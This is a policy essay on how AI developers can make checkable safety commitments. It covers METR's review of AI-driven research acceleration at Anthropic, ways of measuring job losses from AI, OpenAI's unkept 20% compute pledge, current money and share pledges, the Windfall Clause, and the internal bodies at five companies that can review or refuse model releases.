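In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

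METR published this review alongside a fuller estimate, for which its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

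METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

An observer can accept METR's headline of "about twice as fast" and still doubt that Anthropic has met its own definition. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, an acceleration of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, the other 20%, or 0.18, would have happened anyway, and the pace without the additional help from AI would have been 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, less than the doubling the definition requires. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 ÷ 1.36, or just over 2. The calculation is crude and ignores whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

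Ajeya Cotra (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Her summary of the threshold includes the comparison with the fastest past rate but omits the comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI. This omission explains part of the difference between her conclusion and the calculation above.

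Outsiders cannot settle the matter from public information. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the company feared that the information could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump and no lasting change in pace, but that adding unreleased internal models makes that argument untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

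The most important statement about the threshold came in a document written for investors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires it to file a registration statement that describes the risks of the business. It filed the original on 26 October and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, with a second amendment eight days later. Zinner compared the wording of all three:

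- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
- **10 November.** It wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The basis was its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not what it had observed from current ones.

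Anthropic has now declared the threshold met on the basis of acceleration, since full substitution still seems some way off. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, could fully automate AI research, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), mentions the suspicion that such statements are partly publicity, since investors may like the idea of a company whose product improves itself. That is possible, but a company can be sued for misleading investors in a filing, and the passage appears among the filing's warnings. Lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of there, but their caution does not easily explain "we have met this threshold", which is a statement of fact.

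Acting on a forecast is sensible here because, as Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress has already taken place by the time benchmarks show it. A company that waited for the benchmarks would always act late. But nobody outside the company can check the forecast. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts of future models from METR's assessment, among other material. A drafter who wants such a threshold to bind a company could require it to publish the forecast along with the verdict, even as a range, so that others can later see whether the forecast was right.

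### What developers can see of paid work

Developers know a lot about how people use their models but almost nothing about what happens to those people. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, praises the Anthropic Economic Index in *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* as an example of a developer sharing its usage data, but describes such examples as exceptions. It argues that developers should publish more because they have "unique visibility into how their models behave in the real world".

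For the Index, Anthropic uses software to match anonymised conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. It then sorts the conversations by how the person and the model share the work. In automation, the user hands over a task, such as writing a product description. In augmentation, the user works on the task with Claude, for example to learn something or improve a draft. In the first Index, from February 2025, Anthropic classed 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. That September it published separate figures for businesses that connect their own software to Claude, which showed 77% automation.

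Classifying a use of AI as automation or augmentation does not establish whether it eliminates jobs. Suppose a support agent uses Claude to draft replies and edits each one before sending it. Anthropic would record this as augmentation, but if every agent can now answer twice as many customers, the employer may need only half as many agents. Conversely, a shopkeeper who has Claude build her a website has automated a task, but she might never have paid anyone to do it.

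OpenAI's GDPval evaluation measures how well models can do professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations set realistic tasks, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, published in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December, a newer OpenAI model did so in about 71%. These results show which work an employer could give to a model, but not whether any employer has done so. Jobs also usually include things that are hard to set as a task, such as finding out what a client really wants.

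OpenAI's economists also studied how people use ChatGPT and found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages on its consumer plans were unrelated to work. A developer tracking automation would therefore learn more from its business customers, but it often has less freedom to study their data.

None of these methods measures hiring, wages or household income. Anthropic can see that a bank sends Claude ten times as many requests as it did a year ago, but not whether the bank has dismissed clerks, stopped replacing those who leave, cut their pay or moved them to better work. Even the bank does not know its former clerks' household income. Payroll firms, tax offices and statistical agencies have those records, and economists could combine them with developers' data if developers published figures by occupation and region.

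Developers may not publish unwelcome findings. In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people close to the situation, that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. In a parting message, one of them, Tom Cunningham, described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and broadened the scope of its economic research. That does not really answer the allegation, because a team can grow while its managers become more selective about what it releases. But most of the evidence is anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect papers that OpenAI never published. A fixed publication schedule would make it harder for a company to withhold bad news.

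### Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to test whether AI is reducing employment. They measure how employment changed after AI tools became common, and compare the change in jobs that AI can largely do ("exposed" jobs) with the change in jobs that it cannot.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed (such as software and office support) | 1,000 | 920 | −8% |
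| Unexposed (such as nursing and plumbing) | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

Employment also fell by 2% in jobs that AI cannot do, and the method assumes that exposed jobs would have fallen by the same percentage without AI. Subtracting this from the 8% fall in exposed jobs gives an estimated AI effect of −8 − (−2) = −6 percentage points, or 60 jobs lost.

Everything depends on that assumption, and there are several ways for it to fail.

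**Interest rates.** Software companies often rely on low interest rates to grow, while people need nurses whatever the rate. Suppose that a rise in interest rates reduces exposed jobs by 6% and unexposed jobs by 2%. AI has then removed only 20 jobs, but the estimate is still 60. This problem could distort estimates from American data, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

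**Offshoring.** If employers moved 30 of the exposed jobs to a country with lower wages, people would still do that work, but domestic payroll records would show the jobs as gone and the method would attribute their loss to AI. The estimate is harder to get right if AI helped cause the move, for instance by translating between the foreign staff and the customers. Some of the 30 jobs would then belong in the estimate, but the payroll records would not show how many.

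**Workers who change occupation.** Suppose that without AI each group would have shrunk to 960. AI removes 40 exposed jobs, leaving 920. Of the people affected, 20 fill unexposed jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, raising that group to 980. These are the figures in the table. The method gives a loss of 60 jobs, although AI removed 40 and reduced total employment by only 20.

Researchers can reduce these dangers by checking that the two groups moved together for years before AI arrived, comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same company, or dropping industries that are especially sensitive to interest rates. None of these steps helps against a shock that hits only the exposed occupations just as AI spreads.

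### What the labour studies have found

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after they allowed for anything that affected a whole company at once. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

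The study deals with the obvious objections better than most. The economists compared jobs within the same company, which removed much of the effect of interest rates, because a company that cannot borrow will usually cut jobs of all kinds. The result also held when they excluded technology companies, and when they excluded jobs that people can do remotely, which are the easiest to send abroad. Using Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation, they found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate. This is some evidence that the split is informative about job losses after all, at least on average.

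A 2025 Danish study found that chatbots had had no significant effect on workers' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of both. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

These results may both be right. A small average effect across workers of all ages can hide a large effect on the youngest, particularly if employers hire fewer beginners rather than cut the pay of existing staff. Danish and American employers also differ. More importantly, both studies use data from before the AI agents of 2026, which can often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The studies are therefore more useful for learning how to measure the effect than for estimating its present size.

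Call centres would be a good place to look for newer evidence, because AI chatbots compete directly with their staff. If worldwide call-centre employment fell by 5% in the years after chatbots spread, offshoring alone could not explain the fall, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila does not reduce the global total.

A fall in call-centre work that coincided with the adoption of chatbots would still be weaker evidence of automation than a comparison with similar jobs that chatbots cannot do. Customers have also been moving from telephones to websites and apps for years, which could reduce call-centre work even without AI.

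A developer's promise about jobs could take account of all this by naming a comparison in advance. For example, the developer might promise a public review if employment of young workers falls 10% further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, according to a named outside source. Such a gap would not prove that AI was the cause, but the company could not choose the measure afterwards or calculate the result itself.

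### Influence, trust and the balance of power

There is much less measurement of disruption that does not come from automated work. Influence operations are the best documented, because companies investigate them and publish what they find. OpenAI's investigators rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. The lowest is for a campaign that stays within one community on one platform, and the highest is for one that provokes a policy response or a call for violence. The scale helps distinguish a serious campaign from one with many fake accounts that mostly interact with each other.

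It measures how far a message spread, however, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Investigators can also rate only the campaigns they catch, and an operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves no trace in any developer's logs. If OpenAI reported twice as many operations next year, there could have been more of them, or its detection could have improved.

Surveys have tracked trust in institutions for decades, but it is very hard to isolate AI's effect on it. The Pew Research Center's figures on Americans' trust in their federal government go back to 1958, when about three-quarters trusted it to do what is right most of the time. By the 2020s, only around a fifth did. Most of that fall happened decades before chatbots existed. A difference-in-differences study would need a comparison group that AI had not affected, which would be hard to find because almost everyone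 in a country shares the same news and elections.

Concentration of power has hardly any agreed measure. Economists can calculate how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Three AI companies with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market would score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and American competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But this score covers only who sells AI, and the greater fear is what a government or company might do with it. A security service that replaced its informers with a cheap model from a competitive market would gain a great deal of power without changing the score.

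Some of the slower changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues would be easier to track. A finance ministry could publish how much of its revenue comes from AI companies and how much from taxes on wages. If the share from wages fell, that would be an early sign that the state needed its workers less. Developers could report how much of their computing power goes to their own research and how much to customers, because a company that keeps its best models for itself may gain influence that its sales do not reflect. METR had planned to check a related figure, the split of Anthropic's compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

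## Committing staff, computing power and money

Watching for large harms takes people, chips and money that a developer could otherwise use to build and sell models. Promising to set some of these resources aside leaves less for that work from the first day, unlike promising to stop at a threshold the company may never reach. Companies often leave out the details outsiders would need to check such a promise, even though staff, chips and dollars should be easy to count.

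A developer can commit several kinds of resource:

- **Research staff**, who look for dangers and work on preventing them.
- **Computing power**, or compute, which safety researchers need for experiments on large models.
- **Grants** to researchers and charities outside the company.
- **Data access**, so that outside economists can study how people use the models.
- **Future profits or shares**, which cost little now but could be worth a great deal if AI makes a company extremely rich.

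There is no accepted standard for how much is enough. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give the staff responsible for systemic risks appropriate money, people and computing power, but the Code sets no amounts. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The best-known promise by a developer was smaller: 20% of its computing power.

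### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

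The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The sixth said the problem had existed from the start. Several said that only Sutskever was powerful enough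 to get compute for the team, which suggests that the public promise had little influence on budget decisions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public statement supports them, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Compute used by other teams might count towards the pledge, because OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could also still deliver in theory, because the four years run until July 2027. Neither point explains why executives kept refusing requests from the team at the centre of the effort when it was so far below the promised share.

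OpenAI did not create a direct successor to the team. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. They gave no new figure for compute in the reply Kahn describes. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but followed Leike to Anthropic that August. OpenAI still does alignment research, but no longer publicly promises it a fifth of the company's computing power.

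### How the base decides the promise

The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to compute OpenAI already had, or had arranged to get, in July 2023. Many readers missed this. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include chips OpenAI had not yet bought.

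The difference is large for a company that is growing fast. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute when it pledges 20%, and later has 1,000. Twenty per cent of the original total is 20 units, or 2% of what the developer now has, whereas 20% of the current total is 200 units. Growth on this scale is realistic. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown about 9.5 times between 2023 and 2025.

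The period was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On a base of 100 units, the team would get 20 units a year under the first reading and 5 under the second. Once the developer had 1,000 units, 5 units would be 0.5% of its compute, while someone who remembered only "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 200 units, or 40 times as much.

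A fixed base is reasonable if the company wants to know exactly what it is giving up. But promising a number of chip-hours would be clearer, because people tend to assume that an amount stated as a percentage will grow with the company.

### What companies and foundations promise now

The largest current pledges are in money and shares. Companies made some of them, and a foundation or individuals made the others.

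| Pledge | Who made it | Size | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic | $200 million | June 2026 |
| Early-career fellowship | Anthropic | $150 million | June 2026 |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | 5% of its shares | October 2026 |
| Curing diseases and AI resilience | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | October 2025 |
| Spending over the following year | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | March 2026 |
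| Founders' donations | Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their wealth or Anthropic equity | January 2026 |

Anthropic's economic programme started small, offering outside researchers awards of $10,000 to $50,000 in 2025 and asking them to share their findings within six months. It also offered free use of its models and "regular public data and research releases" from its Economic Index, but did not commit to dates for the releases. The two pledges in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* are far larger, at $200 million for trials of policies that might help workers and $150 million for a fellowship to help young people extend the benefits of AI to communities across America.

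The research fund favours a few big projects. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. At those sizes, $200 million pays for about 7 to 40 projects. One suggested project is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands a retraining programme to see whether it would cope with mass layoffs. Trials like this are expensive, so large grants make sense. But small studies, such as one that needs only $40,000 and a good dataset, are now worse served, and Anthropic acknowledges that it struggled to manage many small grants.

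Anthropic also employs its own researchers on these questions. It set up the Anthropic Institute to study the effects of AI using information from inside the company, and the institute's work covers economic change, security threats and the automation of AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Its staff have access that a grant would not give outside researchers, but they work for the company they are studying. None of these programmes commits Anthropic to a number of researchers, and a company can reassign its staff quickly, as happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team.

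The two June pledges are large for economic research but small for Anthropic. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Together, the pledges come to less than 0.1% of that. The comparison is rough, since the leases are for equipment that earns revenue, but it suggests that Anthropic could spend several times as much on this research without noticeably slowing its growth.

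### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The Foundation announced at the time an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, meaning work to help society withstand the dangers of AI. It gave no timetable, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants to Address AI’s Impact* (2026).

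The OpenAI Foundation's actual grants that year were much smaller. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes awards to 208 organisations for purposes such as AI literacy, technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. These purposes have little to do with societal-scale risks.

In March 2026, the Foundation wrote that over the next year it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. It said this "includes" early spending towards the $25 billion, which does not cover jobs or community programmes. Adding the two figures would therefore count some of the money twice. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, however, treats the whole $1 billion as a first instalment of the $25 billion.

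At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a public charity. A new organisation may also need time to find good projects, but if the Foundation believes AI will transform society within a few years, it has a strong reason to spend faster.

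### Shares and founders' wealth

Anthropic's largest promises are in its own shares. It put 846.8 million of them, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to its stock market filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fund might donate large sums to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who have lost their jobs.

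Outsiders can confirm from the filing that Anthropic moved the shares, whereas they had no way to check OpenAI's compute. However, Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it still owns the shares through the fund until the fund gives something away. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form to keep its options open between different kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, but is otherwise largely free to decide what benefits the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

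The founders' pledge is a personal promise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he and his co-founders had all "pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". Lichtenberg describes the pledge as 80% of their Anthropic equity. The two amounts are nearly the same while most of a founder's wealth is in Anthropic shares, but they can differ once she diversifies. If a founder whose entire wealth is $10 billion in Anthropic shares sells $4 billion of them to buy other investments, 80% of her wealth is still $8 billion, but 80% of her remaining Anthropic shares is only $4.8 billion.

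Anthropic's staff have also made pledges, which the company matches with its own shares. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of employees take part and that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares in total will go to the public good. Each group's portion can be estimated from Lichtenberg's figures. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, there are about 16.9 billion in all. Seven founders with about 240 million each hold 1.68 billion, and 80% of that is 1.34 billion, or about 8% of the company. The fund adds 5%, so staff pledges and the company's matching shares would make up the remaining 7% or so.

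So well over a third of the 20% depends on seven people keeping their promises. They may well do so, but the record of similar promises is mixed. Critics of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, complain that most signatories have yet to do so (Fortune, 2026). A donation is much more secure once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, because the donor cannot take them back and the money can go only to charity.

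Anthropic could not make its founders keep their pledges to donate, and the founders have not promised to spend the money on the risks of AI. A founder who gave everything to malaria research would keep her pledge without supporting any work on societal-scale risks. A drafter should therefore not count founders' pledges towards a company's safety budget.

### What a checkable pledge must state

The failure of OpenAI's pledge shows what a better one would contain.

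A commitment to a percentage of resources needs to state what total the percentage refers to, such as all the compute the company used in that quarter. A fixed amount of money or chip-hours doesn't need a stated total, but it becomes a smaller share of the company's resources as the company grows.

The pledge should set a minimum for each quarter or year. If it sets only a final date, the company can postpone nearly everything to the last year, when it may have new managers and priorities.

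The hardest part of these commitments is deciding what counts as safety work, because a lot of it also improves the product. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. In Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests asking whether the wish to succeed commercially could justify the same decision. If so, the work should probably not count. OpenAI partly dealt with this in 2023 by writing that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

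Someone outside the team that spends the money should confirm the figure. Computing clusters already record which jobs use which chips, so an auditor could calculate a share of compute without seeing the research. But the auditor would need the company's cooperation, and Anthropic dropped a similar check during METR's assessment.

The commitment could require a company that falls short to publish the gap and add it to the next quarter's minimum. Without such a rule, the staff who lose out can only complain or resign, as Leike did.

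A pledge can meet all five requirements in three sentences, for example: "In each quarter of 2027, we will use at least 10% of our research compute for work on controlling future models, excluding work on current products. An outside auditor will publish the share within 60 days. We will add any shortfall to the next quarter's minimum."

Two current pledges do only moderately well by these standards.

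| Requirement | OpenAI Foundation, $1 billion | Anthropic's research fund, $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Clear: a minimum in dollars | Clear: a sum in dollars |
| Period | Clear: about a year from March 2026 | No deadline for spending it |
| What counts | Four broad areas, with no minimum for each | Fairly clear: outside research on economic effects, with five priorities |
| Who certifies it | Nobody named, though tax filings should eventually show the grants | Nobody named |
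| Shortfall | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |

The Foundation could spend $900 million on medical research and still reach its total, so it has guaranteed very little for jobs or AI resilience. It also says only that it "expects" to spend the money, which is a forecast, although ChatAI's headline calls it a pledge. Anthropic is more specific about the purpose, but it could take ten years to hand out the $200 million and still keep its commitment. Each could fix its main weakness by adding one sentence to its commitment. Anthropic already grades itself publicly on its safety roadmap and could report its spending the same way.

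One argument against being this strict is that it is hard to predict the future well enough to write good binding commitments, which is why Karnofsky thinks companies' commitments should generally be non-binding. For example, a safety team might have no useful experiment for a tenth of the company's chips in a particular quarter, and a rigid quota would encourage it to waste them. This is a good reason to let unused compute carry over, or to let the company change the share after giving notice. But it doesn't justify leaving the base or the period vague, since a company can state both without predicting anything.

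### The Windfall Clause

All these pledges are small compared with what a developer might earn if AI could do most human work. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any profits they could hardly earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI, such as profits of 1% or more of the world's economic output. Saudi Aramco's profit of about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest ever, was around 0.16% of world output.

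The share would rise with profits in bands, as income tax does. In a hypothetical schedule, a company might give none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of everything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, the bands begin at $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with profits of $2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion on the middle band and $160 billion on the top one, or about 8.5% of its profits.

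O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies might agree because signing costs almost nothing today, the windfall will probably never come, and the promise may win goodwill from staff, governments and the public in the meantime. They also argued that American corporate law would allow it, since courts give directors a lot of freedom over donations. Unlike revenue from a national tax, the money could go to people anywhere in the world.

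The most serious objection is that the clause may be hard to enforce. John Bridge argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022) that a company with AI powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to ignore a court. A company could also avoid the clause without defying a court, by moving profits to an affiliate or spending all its revenue on more chips. A developer that kept reinvesting everything might come to dominate the economy without ever reporting a large profit. A pledge of shares is harder to avoid in this way, because shares can gain value even if the company reports no profit.

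Another worry is that a company that gives money away has less to invest than its rivals. The high threshold mostly removes this worry, since a company that earns 1% of world output is unlikely to be short of cash. But it also means that help may come too late. Unemployment could rise a long way before any one developer earned $1.2 trillion a year, particularly if competition between developers kept prices low and most of the gains went to their customers.

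OpenAI had adopted something similar in 2019. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to its non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit would receive the other $4 billion. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit ordinary shares, about 26% of the company, with a right to more if the company's value rises enough. The non-profit gained a valuable stake that it can use now, but it lost its claim to nearly everything in the extreme case the Windfall Clause was meant for. The change also shows that a company can renegotiate a windfall promise when the windfall begins to look plausible.

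Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also has a rising schedule. The board may add 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. How large the fund could become depends on how Anthropic counts the increases. If the company's value grew tenfold, the fund could reach 41% of the company if each step were 50% of the original baseline (18 steps), but only 15% if each step were 50% more than the last (five steps). The additions are at the board's discretion, so only the initial 5% is a commitment.

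Governments could get a share of the wealth from AI without relying on companies' promises. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund that would own stock in AI companies. It also reports that Amodei has suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Anthropic writes that voluntary action "isn't a substitute for a government response".

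## Setting up bodies that can review and refuse

A promise to spend money or hold back a model does little if the executives who made it can quietly drop it. Most frontier developers have therefore given a person or group a stated right to review their decisions, and a few have also granted a right to reject them. These reviewers range from a single employee to a board committee.

McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that a company controls an AI system only if somebody there can notice that something has gone badly wrong, object to the decision, shut the system down and undo what was decided. That person must also have "something to lose" by failing to act. McKee also wants evidence that outsiders can check: a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Few existing review bodies meet all of these conditions.

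### The bodies at five companies

Anthropic has three such bodies: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer, a member of staff, carries out the company's policy on catastrophic risks, approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy and oversees whether the work gets enough resources. Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the officer. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The board and the trust are above the officer. The trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and elect a majority of the board.

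OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who does not sit on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that this committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk.

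The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave three councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Meta's 2025 framework leaves decisions to unnamed senior leaders. xAI's framework from the same year makes employees called "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, but it does not provide for a body that can refuse a launch.

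The table uses "marginal risk" for the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers' models already impose.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | When the company must ask it | Can it refuse? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Full risk reports, staff criticism, reports of breaches | For every risk report and relevant model decisions | Yes, with the chief executive | Not stated |
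| Anthropic's board | The trust elects a majority | Risk reports after approval, quarterly updates on breaches | For policy changes, and when marginal risk is central | Yes, in those cases | The trust, by electing different directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Risk reports after approval, regular briefings | When marginal risk is central; consulted on policy changes | Yes, when marginal risk is central | Nobody directly, but an amendment could reduce its powers |
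| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Test results and safeguards | Before release of covered models | No, it recommends | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Briefings on major releases, material changes to the frameworks | No stated duty to get its approval for each release | Yes, it can halt a release | Not stated, presumably the full board |
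| Google DeepMind's councils | Google and Google DeepMind | Safety arguments for models that reach a threshold | Before general release of such a model | Yes, but which council decides is unclear | Not stated |
| Meta's senior leaders | Meta's management | Risk assessments | Before release of a frontier model | Yes | The chief executive |
| xAI's risk owners | xAI's management | Not stated | Not stated | No stated power | xAI's management |

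Many entries are "Not stated". These gaps matter most in the last column, because a body's right to refuse means little if someone more senior can reverse its decision without telling anyone.

### One decision under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic describes its procedure in the most detail. Suppose it has a model that could help a small team make a biological weapon if the team got round the safeguards, and two rivals already sell similar models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a decision to go ahead passes through these steps:

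1. **Drafting.** Anthropic's specialists assess the danger and write a risk report. For each threat, they describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.
2. **Internal criticism.** Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. **Approval.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model.
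4. **Notice.** They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.
5. **Joint approval in some cases.** If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

Sending the criticism along with the report is a good rule, because directors who saw only the report would not know which conclusions the company's own experts had disputed. But the board and trust ordinarily learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. Anthropic also doesn't explain what happens if the two executives disagree. If both must approve, the officer has a veto over the chief executive, which would be unusual for an employee.

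In the example, somebody at Anthropic would probably argue that if Anthropic's model refused to help an attacker, the attacker could use a rival's model instead. That is an argument from marginal risk, so the fifth step should apply.

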